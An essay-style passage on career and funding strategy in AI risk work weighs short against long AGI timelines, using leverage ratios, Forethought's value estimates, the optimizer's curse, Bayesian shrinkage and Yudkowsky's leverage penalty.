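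Funders may also have better things to spend money on if AI comes later. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on short timelines, because new organisations need time to start and new researchers need training. A slower takeoff might leave a long period in which AI can do a researcher's work and humans can still control it. Funders could then use as many equally skilled AIs for research as they could pay for, without having to find and train people.

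People will probably understand the problem better in 2035 or 2045, after eight or eighteen more years of science and philosophy. Some of the dangers Forethought worries about, such as AI-assisted coups, have had thorough public analysis only in the last few years. But part of this gain may be illusory. Someone who replied to Kokotajlo's question pointed out that if transformative AI is close, people already know a lot about what it will be like, and if it is far off, they may need years to learn as much. The respondent thought the two effects roughly cancelled.

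Some projects produce results only after many years. In 2009, Ord and a friend founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked with hindsight, and most new organisations and fields don't grow like that, but they show that a large multiplier for long timelines is possible. That matters to anyone who wants to use a large multiplier for short ones. In earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord had found that some labour is most valuable early and some is most valuable late. He encouraged more work over the following decade on growth, self-improvement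 and setting the right course.

Delaney lists two more reasons for patience. The Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI for safety, in which case a later government would be easier to persuade. Preparing for the best possible futures may also take time. He suggests focusing on timelines around the 30th percentile, which would be about 2030 on the Metaculus forecast of AGI. So although he finds the case for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger, he would not have most people plan for the next twelve months. He thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

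### Forethought's estimate

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the note published by Forethought in January 2026, put numbers on a consideration that most earlier discussions had left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when AI arrives. Let *S* be the probability of avoiding a takeover, and *V* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The value of the future as a whole is then roughly *S* × *V*, which people can raise in two ways:

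- takeover impact = Δ*S* × *V*, where Δ*S* is the increase in the chance of avoiding a takeover
- trajectory impact = *S* × Δ*V*, where Δ*V* is the improvement in the future that follows

Work that prevents AI-assisted coups or helps societies reason better has trajectory impact. Earlier arguments about leverage mostly compared Δ*S* between timelines and treated *V* as fixed.

To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of the expected value lies in the chance of a near-best future, and that several kinds of failure in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. For each failure, they each give a probability of avoiding it, conditional on avoiding a takeover and all the failures in the rows above. They do this for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

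| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
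| People reflect well and different value systems reach good bargains | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as Forethought gives it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

A fifth factor covers everything else a near-best future requires. They had no strong view on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

If automation comes in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that lead, with extreme concentration of power following about half the time. The risk is therefore 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table's top row. If automation comes in 2035 instead, a slower takeoff cuts the risk of an American coup to 10%, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%. Those two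 changes explain much of why 2035 does better than the dates on either side, since early arrival favours whoever controls the leading project and late arrival gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up.

Dividing the products for 2035 by those for 2027 gives 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore have to cut it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points if it came in 2027 for the earlier date to offer more leverage. If that person could cut the risk three times as much in the 2027 case, the leverage ratio would be 3 / 1.29 = 2.3 on Taylor's figures and 1.9 on MacAskill's. The stated advantage of 2035 over 2045 is 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower the 1.93 to about 1.75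 without changing the order of the dates.

Forethought gives different advice to different people on this basis. Researchers and policymakers who know the subject well and can start immediately could plausibly reduce risk by the extra 30–50% that short timelines require, so it advises them to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus closer to 2035, because money takes longer to use well. For people who want trajectory impact, *S* matters more than *V*. *S* is probably higher on longer timelines, since more people will have worked on preventing a takeover and institutions will have had more warning. MacAskill and Taylor could not tell whether Δ*V* is larger or smaller on long timelines, so they tentatively advise these people to focus on dates like 2045. For them, the leverage ratio is below 1, and the leverage argument counts against focusing on short timelines.

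Both strongly doubt their own numbers. Taylor calls most of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last factor. Before the exercise, both thought the future would probably go better the later AI arrived. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily make short timelines come out best. The table supports this caution. If the two bottom factors, on values and on reflection, were the same in 2027 and 2035, the ratio would fall from 1.29 to about 1.04 for Taylor and from 1.54 to about 1.06 for MacAskill. They also disagree most about those two factors, and Taylor's probability that good enough values will prevail is about three and a half times MacAskill's.

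The forecasters' ratios agree much better than their absolute figures, because a consistently pessimistic forecaster is pessimistic about every date. The ratios are also limited because every factor is a probability and cannot exceed 100%. On Taylor's figures, a guaranteed near-best future in 2035 would be worth only 4.8 times as much as the future she expects after 2027. MacAskill and Taylor most emphasize the conceptual point that an estimate of leverage has to include the value of what is being saved.

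### The DIAL calculation

A post in the newsletter Multiplier attempts a full set of weights. Its author argues that people planning their careers should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen and how much they could influence them. He starts from a rough estimate, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, that 15% of decision importance falls before 2029. The estimate places importance noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for the automation of AI research, because some important decisions come after that milestone. The author then multiplies importance by leverage, rescales the products to add up to 100%, and calls the result a DIAL distribution (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage).

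| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The multipliers move the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest. The post's example is somebody deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036 and have no effect afterwards. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Weighted by decision importance alone, going straight to work scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45). Adding the multipliers raises the score for work to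 90 and leaves the degree at 63.

The author says that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones. But going straight to work is better than doing the degree as long as the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, which is much less than 3. This conclusion is more sensitive to the assumption that the degree's benefit ends in 2036. If the benefit continued, and work after 2036 had the same leverage as work in the early 2030s, the multiplier would have to exceed about 2.3.

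The calculation also applies multipliers based on when transformative AI arrives to Greenblatt's percentages, even though those percentages describe when decisions happen. A decision in 2028 could matter a great deal even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040. Work on that decision would be valuable because it is neglected, but not because short timelines are riskier, and the table still applies the full multiplier of 3. The 44% weight for short timelines may therefore be too high.

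### The ratio needed at each probability

The table shows the break-even ratio, (1 − *p*) / *p*, next to the weights that the two ratios in the DIAL calculation would produce. The ratio of 3 compares the period before 2029 with the eight years after it, and the ratio of 9 compares the same period with everything after 2036.

| Probability of short timelines | Ratio that gives them half the weight | Weight at a ratio of 3 | Weight at a ratio of 9 |
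|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 43% | 69% |
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 19 | 14% | 32% |
| 1% | 99 | 3% | 8% |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 0.0003% | 0.0009% |

The published figures are small. Forethought doesn't give a leverage ratio, but its value estimates lower any ratio based on risk reduction alone by at most a third. A ratio of 3 gives short timelines half the weight if their probability is 25%, and a ratio of 9 does so if it is 10%. Ord's 10% for the next three years is at the bottom of that range, and the careful sceptic's 1% is far below it. For a probability of one in a million to get half the weight, the ratio would have to be more than 100,000 times the largest published one.

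Anyone proposing a ratio of 99 would have to explain where it came from. On the S-shaped curve, differences in risk could produce it only if the probability of success were about 50% if AI came early and 99.75% if it came later. For neglectedness alone to produce it, the field would have to become about 700 times as large, with the exponent of 0.3. Several smaller advantages could also multiply to 99, but whether to trust that result depends on how the errors in the factors combine.

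### Why weight is not a share of effort

How people should divide their time between short and long timelines depends on how quickly returns diminish, so a weight of 43% on short timelines does not mean that people should spend 43% of their time on them. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of world *i* and *e*ᵢ the share of effort that goes to it. If returns are linear, the total value is the sum of *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, which is highest when all effort goes to the world with the highest weight. With two worlds, short timelines would then get no effort at a weight of 49% and all of it at 51%.

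With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort in a world adds the same amount of value, and the total value is the sum of *w*ᵢ log *e*ᵢ. An extra hour in world *i* is worth *w*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ. If an hour is worth more in one world than in another, moving an hour there increases the total, so the best division makes an hour worth the same in every world. This happens when each world's share of effort equals its weight. A world with 43% of the weight should get 43% of the effort only if returns are logarithmic.

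Research that follows Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 falls between the two. The best share of effort for each world is then proportional to its weight raised to the power 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. Weights of 43% and 57% give shares of 40% and 60%, while the DIAL weights of 44, 24, 19 and 13% give shares of about 52, 22, 16 and 9%. With diminishing returns of this kind, every world with a reasonable weight gets some effort, and the world with the largest weight gets somewhat more than in proportion to its weight.

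These shares apply to the whole field. One researcher is a small enough part of it that their own returns are nearly linear, so they should usually specialise in whichever world gets the least effort relative to its weight. If short timelines deserve 44% of the effort and already get 60%, the next researcher does more good by preparing for a later date. Multiplier leaves open whether the field's present division is far from what its weights imply. This comparison can easily count neglectedness twice. If a leverage multiplier already includes how few people work on short timelines, it describes the value of the next hour, and dividing the resulting weight by current effort adjusts for neglectedness again.

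Errors in timeline forecasts may matter less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a funder nearly certain of short timelines, with a median of 2027, and one nearly certain of medium timelines, with a median of 2039. According to Cook's summary, a funder who moves from medium to short timelines and adopts the best spending plan for them gains 40% in utility, while one who makes the opposite change gains 20%. But Cook's fuller analysis reports the greatest gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, so the model is a poor guide to which error is worse. It does suggest that even a complete change of mind raises utility by only tens of percent, and that changes of less than ten percentage points add almost nothing. Someone unsure whether short timelines have a 15% or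 20% chance could reasonably stop refining the forecast.

### What the work is worth if AI comes late

Preparation for early AI is often still useful if AI comes late, which the comparison so far has ignored. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because he expects that work to stay useful, and do little harm, if AI comes late. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Forethought gives the example of researchers who prepare for AI in 2027 and so build a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI doesn't arrive that year.

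Let *t* be the fraction of a long-timeline project's value that short-timeline work keeps if AI comes late, and assume that the long-timeline project achieves nothing if AI comes soon. The short-timeline work is then better in expectation whenever the leverage ratio exceeds

(1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / *p*

Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. If usefulness declines at a constant rate, between 27% and 71% of it would still be useful after eight years. With a 20% probability of short timelines, the ratio needed then falls from 4 to between 1.2 and 2.9, so even the modest published ratios are high enough. With a 1% probability, it falls from 99 to between 29 and 72, which those modest ratios do not reach. The ratio needed would rise if the long-timeline project produced something useful early,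 as a doctoral student might in the first year.

Ord doubts that so much of the work should aim at short timelines. He describes hedging against early AI as giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came soon. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little hedging, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are betting that AI will come early. Acting as if one period were certain is a mistake even when that period is the most likely. For example, the most likely period for transformative AI in Kokotajlo's distribution is the next US presidential term, with a 35% chance, compared with 28% for the current term.

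Ord gives writing a book as an example of a project that people dismiss too quickly. A book takes about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to have a real effect. On Ord's forecast, it would come too late about one time in five, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their next best, so if it takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

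The leverage argument reduces the book's value further. If work in the next five years has three times the leverage of later work, the 20% chance of early arrival gets 43% of the weight and the book keeps 57% of its value. To match a project that pays off whether AI comes early or late, the book then has to be about 1.75 times as good, compared with 1.25 times when leverage is equal. Ord accepts that neglectedness can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. So he and Greenblatt agree on how to do the calculation, but differ over the size of the multiplier, the probability of early arrival and how well work transfers.

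*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists "Choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a common mistake. Someone who wants above all to avoid regret will give too much attention to whichever failure would feel worst, which for some people is being unprepared when AI comes early and for others is having given up a career for a deadline that never came. For example, an author would regret writing a book that came out too late, but that is a poor reason not to write one.

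Some actions that assume short timelines do harm if AI comes late. A campaigner who announces that transformative AI will arrive by 2027 may be ignored in 2030. Ord advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them on long timelines, or to compromise their values for the sake of those who run companies and governments now. Eli Lifland, whose own forecasts are short, also wrote, posting as elifland, that people mostly shouldn't take actions that will backfire badly if timelines are long, though he allowed some exceptions.

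How much harm an action can do if AI comes late and still be worth taking depends heavily on *p*, the probability that AI comes soon. Suppose an action does *L* units of good if AI comes soon and *h* units of harm if it comes late, compared with doing nothing. It is worth taking only if *h* is less than *pL* / (1 − *p*). At a probability of 20% and a leverage of 3, the action breaks even if it does 0.75 units of harm when AI comes late. At 1%, the limit is about 0.03 units, so a person with that forecast should refuse almost any action that would lose them much credibility or money if AI takes longer than three years.

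## Checking whether multiplied leverage factors lead to fanaticism

A world with a 1% probability needs a leverage ratio of 99 to get half the weight, and that is far above any published figure. But several modest advantages can multiply to a large one. Suppose someone gives five reasons why work achieves more if AI comes soon: few people are working on the problem, the easiest tasks are still undone, the risk is higher, the near future is easier to predict, and the whole future is at stake. If each reason multiplies leverage by 3, the leverage ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and the 1% world gets 243/(243 + 99) = 71% of the weight.

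This is the most worrying form of the objection that leverage figures are guesswork with no upper limit, because no single step looks extravagant. A sixth factor of 3 would raise the weight to 88%. Thirteen such factors would give a one-in-a-million world more than half the weight, and 21 would do the same for a one-in-ten-billion world. A person who can always think of another factor can therefore justify almost any gamble, which would be fanaticism in practice even if they had never accepted it as a principle.

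### Reasons that do not belong in the product

Multiplying the five factors makes sense only if each one measures something different. One way to check is to follow the steps from an hour of work to the good it does:

*L* = *V* × (Δ*Q* / Δ*S*) × (Δ*S* / Δ*E*)

Here *E* is hours of work, *S* is how well prepared the world is, *Q* is the probability of success and *V* is the value of success. The last term is the preparation an extra hour produces, and the middle term is how much that preparation raises the probability of success. A reason for higher leverage has to change one of these three terms, and two reasons that change the same term may be the same reason in different words.

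Neglectedness and the supply of easy tasks overlap in this way. An extra hour achieves more in a small field mainly because a larger field would already have done the easy tasks. If someone derives a factor of 3 for neglectedness from a curve of diminishing returns, then multiplying by another 3 for easy tasks counts the same curve twice. Predictability also affects the last term, but it can keep its own factor because it reduces the share of work that is wasted. Riskiness belongs to the middle term. People sometimes say that early AI is riskier because so few people have prepared for it, which counts neglectedness a third time.

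The size of the future cancels when one timeline's leverage is divided by the other's. If success would allow 10³⁰ people to live, it would do so whether transformative AI came in 2027 or 2040. That number may be a good reason to work on AI risk rather than something else, but *V* can affect the choice of timeline only if it differs between dates. Forethought's estimates of that difference slightly favour 2035 over 2027.

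The list is also one-sided. Forethought's note points out that the usual argument for short timelines leaves out how resources would grow and understanding would improve by a later date. Someone who gives a factor of 3 to every reason on one side should be willing to do the same for reasons on the other. The table shows these corrections one at a time, still with invented factors.

| Correction | Leverage ratio | Weight of the 1% world |
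|---|---|---|
| Five factors of 3 | 243 | 71% |
| Take out the size of the future | 81 | 45% |
| Count neglectedness and easy tasks once | 27 | 21% |
| Divide by 3 for growth in resources and by 3 for better understanding | 3 | 3% |

The three-term formula also allows a rough check against figures from the discussion of leverage. Taylor's estimates make success in 2027 worth about 0.78 times as much as success in 2035. Neglectedness gave a factor between 1.7 and 3.5. The middle term was 2.8 for an optimist who gave success a 50% chance if AI came soon, and 0.19 for a pessimist who gave it 5%. Multiplying the three terms gives a ratio between 3.7 and 7.5 for the optimist and between 0.25 and 0.5 for the pessimist. Better prediction could raise both ratios, but it would have to multiply even the optimist's by more than 30 to reach 243.

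### Picking the most favourable estimate

Honest estimates can still produce an inflated product if people choose among them. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum page on the subject, quotes their simplest example. An analyst estimates the value of three options, all worth exactly zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

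The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and published corrected figures. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.07. Leverage estimates are probably closer to the first case, because rival estimates of a factor often differ by less than the errors in them.

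Suppose that all five true factors are 1, so early AI offers no advantage, and that each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. (The error figures in this section are illustrative.) If the arguer has three estimates of each factor and uses the highest, the logarithm of each factor is too large by 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.6, which makes the factor about 1.8 instead of 1. Five such factors multiply to nearly 20, so the 1% world gets about 17% of the weight instead of 1%.

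Choosing which reasons to mention has the same effect as choosing among estimates. If fifteen considerations are all truly neutral, and the arguer lists the five that look most favourable to short timelines, the product of their estimated factors will typically be about 37. Someone who wants to justify starting a ten-year project could list the five that look least favourable and get about 1/37, and neither person has to be dishonest. Coverage Critic (2019), a writer on charity evaluation, observes that even an informal comparison of funding opportunities involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation, so the optimiser's curse can affect people who never write down a number.

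### How errors grow in a product

Now suppose that nobody has picked favourable estimates and that the five factors are separate. With an error of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 has an 80% chance of lying between 1.2 and 7.4, which is an optimistically narrow range for a quantity nobody can observe. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the product has an error of 0.7 × √5, or about 1.57. The median stays at 243, but the 80% interval runs from 33 to 1,800.

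The mean is far above the median because a product that is too high by a factor of ten raises the average much more than one that is too low by a factor of ten lowers it. For lognormal errors like these, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the size of the error in the product. Here the mean is 243 × 3.4, or about 827. Someone who maximises expected value uses the mean, so the weight they give the 1% world rises from 71% to 89%.

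Admitting to knowing less about the improbable world has therefore made the person more confident in it. If the error in each factor were 1.5 instead of 0.7, the mean would be about 67,000 and the weight 99.9%, although the median would still be 243. Narrowing the errors would weaken the case for short timelines, and a careless researcher would have no reason to do it. This resembles Pascal's mugging more than anything in the published case for short timelines does, because most of the expected value comes from the remote possibility that the leverage is enormous.

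The average also depends on whether the uncertainty is about leverage on short timelines or on long ones. The figure of 827 is right if leverage on short timelines is uncertain and leverage on long timelines is known. If instead leverage on long timelines is the uncertain one, its average is 3.4/243 of the leverage on short timelines, which makes the effective ratio 71 and the weight 42%. The same five factors with the same errors can therefore give a weight of 42% or 89%. To avoid this, people should estimate leverage on short and long timelines separately, in a common unit, and divide only at the end.

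Assuming that the errors are independent is also generous, because someone who overestimates how much researchers can achieve in a hurry will probably overestimate several factors at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the 80% interval for the product widens to between 7.5 and 7,800.

### Shrinking the estimate toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought many donors were making this kind of mistake. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected to ranking charities by rough formulas without considering how reliable the formulas were. Donors who reasoned this way would have to let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if they made a wild guess that the same money would save two lives through medical research. Charities would also have an incentive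 to keep their operations vague, since donors would judge them by theoretical estimates instead of results.

His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. A website that ranks beers does this by treating every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews then produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. For estimates without a number of reviews, Karnofsky uses the size of the errors. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted value is

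adjusted value = (*m* / *a* + *x* / *b*) / (1 / *a* + 1 / *b*)

where *m* is the mean of the prior, *a* is its variance, *x* is the estimate and *b* is the variance of its error. The rougher the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior.

Karnofsky applies this to a mugger who claims that paying him is worth *X*. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X*. The adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1, from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Karnofsky adds that people who instead allow a 99.99% chance that the claim is wrong, and multiply it by 0.0001, may think they are being very cautious but have not adjusted nearly enough.

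The same method works on the logarithms of leverage ratios. Suppose that before any calculation, someone thinks the ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. That gives an 80% chance that the ratio is between 0.28 and 3.6. The logarithm of 243 is 5.49, and the variance of its error is 2.45, so the adjusted logarithm is 5.49 / (1 + 2.45) = 1.59. The median ratio is then about 5, which lowers the weight of the 1% world from 71% to about 5%. Using the adjusted mean of 7 instead would make the weight about 7%.

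After the adjustment, greater error in the estimates no longer raises the leverage. If the error in each factor is 1.5, the adjusted median falls to 1.6 and the mean to 2.5. The adjustment shrinks modest leverage claims much less than large products of factors. A single estimated factor of 3 with an error of 0.7 shrinks only to 2.1, so a world with a probability of 20% gets 34% of the weight instead of 43%.

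But the prior is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. The table shows the results of applying different priors to the same estimate of 243.

| Prior for the leverage ratio | 80% range before the estimate | Adjusted median | Weight of the 1% world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 to 3.6 | 4.9 | 5% |
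| Centred on 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.8 to 11 | 11 | 10% |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.08 to 13 | 30 | 23% |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 1, for each factor separately | 0.06 to 18 | 40 | 29% |

The bottom row is especially awkward for anyone who hoped the adjustment would be mechanical. Expecting each factor to be near 1 leaves the 1% world with six times as much weight, even though it sounds like the same modest assumption as expecting the product to be near 1.

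A similar disagreement appeared in the comments on Karnofsky's post. David Barry took an estimate that one kind of charity saves a life for $100, and asked what cost per life a donor should have expected beforehand if that estimate was in the top 5%. The prior is about $4,500 if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, and about $260 if they differ by one. GiveWell's post acknowledges that a prior needs a reference class, and that people can reasonably argue about which one to use. Karnofsky preferred to rely on intuition openly and let others challenge it, though he admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

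In some fields, researchers can settle much of this with data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the options themselves to estimate how widely their true values vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a related correction to A/B tests, the randomised experiments that companies use to choose between versions of a product. A company with hundreds of past experiments can see how large real effects usually are. Nobody has hundreds of past leverage ratios to compare with their outcomes, so a prior for leverage has to come from looser comparisons, such as how often earlier movements were right to think the next few years were decisive.

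Toby Ord, also commenting on the post, agreed that people should shrink rough estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought that a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for Pascal's mugging, and that Karnofsky was criticising bad calculations of expected value, not the aim of maximising it. The result of the adjustment depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Promising more hurts Karnofsky's mugger only because the error grows as fast as the promise. If the error on the log scale stays fixed, as in the leverage example, a larger claimed ratio still produces a larger adjusted one, and a claimed ratio of 7.7 million would be enough to give the 1% world half the weight.

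A prior that makes extreme ratios more likely protects even less. If the chance that the true ratio exceeds *R* falls only in proportion to 1/*R*, and likewise for very small ratios, an estimate of 243 shrinks to about 22. The prior then divides every larger claim with the same error by about 12. Shrinkage therefore protects well against ordinary overestimates in a product of five guesses, but it won't stop a mugger who can name any number unless his claims also become less reliable as they grow.

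Independent evidence makes the conclusion depend less on the prior. Karnofsky gave much more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, because averaging their results reduces the error. A second estimate of 243 based on the same five reasons would add little, but a survey of how many people work on each problem, or a record of how quickly past safety work became useful, would add more.

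### Whether the argument slides toward ever-nearer dates

If work on AI in three years has more leverage than work on AI in ten, work on AI next year might have more still, and work on AI next week the most of all. A critic could fairly suspect an argument that always recommended preparing for an earlier date. A simple model shows when this happens. Let the weight of arrival at a time *t* years from now be proportional to

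e^(−(*h* + *g*)*t*) × min(1, *t* / *s*)

The yearly hazard *h* is the rate at which transformative AI arrives if it has not arrived already. Other people's effort grows at rate *g*, and the model assumes that an hour of work loses value at the same rate. The work takes *s* years to finish, and until then it is useful in proportion to how much is done.

With *h* = 0.07, there is about a 19% chance of arrival within three years. Let *g* be 0.25 and *s* be two years. All three values are illustrative, and they give these weights relative to the peak:

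| Arrival from now | Weight relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.3% |
| One month | 8% |
| Six months | 40% |
| One year | 69% |
| Two years | 100% |
| Five years | 38% |
| Ten years | 8% |

The weight goes to zero as the date gets closer to the present, because there is no time to finish anything. It peaks at two years, when the work is complete and other people have not yet caught up. In general, the peak comes at the earlier of *s* and 1 / (*h* + *g*). Here 1 / (*h* + *g*) is about three years, so the weight for a five-year project peaks at three years, when the project is only partly finished.

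The probability of arrival in the first three years is 19%, but those years get 48% of the total weight, which is what a leverage ratio of about 4 would produce. This shift is considerable, but the first month still gets less than 0.1%. Even for work that needs no preparation, such as a decision by someone already in charge of safety at an AI company, the first month gets only 2.6%, because arrival within a month is so unlikely.

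The slide would happen if leverage grew fast enough as the date approached. If leverage doubled each time the remaining time halved, it would cancel the loss from unfinished work. The weight would then no longer fall to zero, although any short period would still have little of it. If leverage quadrupled with each halving, the period between three and six months away would have about as much weight as the period between six months and a year away, and so would each shorter period produced by halving again. These halvings never end, so the moments just ahead would take all the weight, whatever the hazard.

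Nothing in the case for short timelines suggests growth like that. The number of people already working on AI risk limits how neglected the next month can be, and predictions cannot become better than perfect. Some emergencies could raise leverage steeply near a deadline, such as when a company is about to release a dangerous model and one employee can stop it. But that employee has evidence about a particular release, and so assigns a high probability to the deadline being near.

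Even if the peak stays at two years, there is another problem. With a constant hazard, the advice is the same every year that AI does not arrive. On these numbers, there is a 50% chance that ten years pass without it. In that case, someone who always followed the peak would have finished five two-year projects and never started a ten-year one. The model gives long projects no extra reward for their length. If they achieve several times as much in the end, as Ord thinks some do, people should include that when they compare projects.

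### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a prior that would handle enormous claims without anyone having to choose its width. Yudkowsky examined the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and called it a leverage penalty. Under this penalty, the probability that one person can decide the fate of *N* others should be inversely proportional to *N*, because very few people can ever be in that position. In Yudkowsky's version, at most ten people can be solely responsible for an event, and at most ten such events can decide a given person's fate. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100-in-*N* chance of being responsible for *N* others. The expected number of people at stake is then at most 100 for any *N*, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

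The penalty can lead to absurd stubbornness. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and opens a portal of blue fire in the sky to prove his powers. His victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain can take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The victim later rejects a colleague's equations for dark energy, which fit all the observations, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

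Yudkowsky replies that ordinary evidence easily overcomes the penalty when the stakes are no larger than the known universe. He supposes that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and a person's eyes take in about a million bits per second, so looking around a room is enough. This assumes that hardly anyone outside early human history has similar experiences, which might not hold if people later ran many simulations of the past. Being one of the perhaps 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the future has a further probability of one in ten million, which takes only about 23 more bits to overcome.

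For larger claims, the penalty makes the response proportional to the evidence. If the portal in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, paying him is worth about a billion lives in expectation, whatever number he names. Yudkowsky found this attractive but suspicious, because the victim pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. He said that if he saw a real portal, he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening.

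The same rule can be adapted to the leverage ratio by applying a penalty that divides a world's probability by its claimed ratio. For the 1% world with a ratio of 243, the product of probability and leverage is 0.01 × (1 / 243) × 243 = 0.01, the same as if the ratio were 1. Another factor of 3 adds nothing, because the prior also falls by a factor of 3. Offsetting the penalty for each factor takes evidence that is three times as likely if the factor is real as if it is not, or about 1.6 bits. The whole ratio of 243 needs about eight bits. A count of the people now working on AI risk could provide enough evidence for the neglectedness factor. It is harder to see what could provide enough for a claim about whether early AI is riskier.

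Yudkowsky thought that applying these lessons to charities that reduce existential risk was probably a bad idea. He argued that almost all the improbability lies in being an early human at all, so someone who accepts that should also accept the small remainder. He also rejected the reply that people who think they are important are usually deluded. Anyone who puts themselves in that group, and then treats every further argument as a likely delusion, can never discover that they are in an important position. But he was defending people who have evidence of their position, and a track record of failed predictions about decisive decades is still a fair reason to ask for more evidence.

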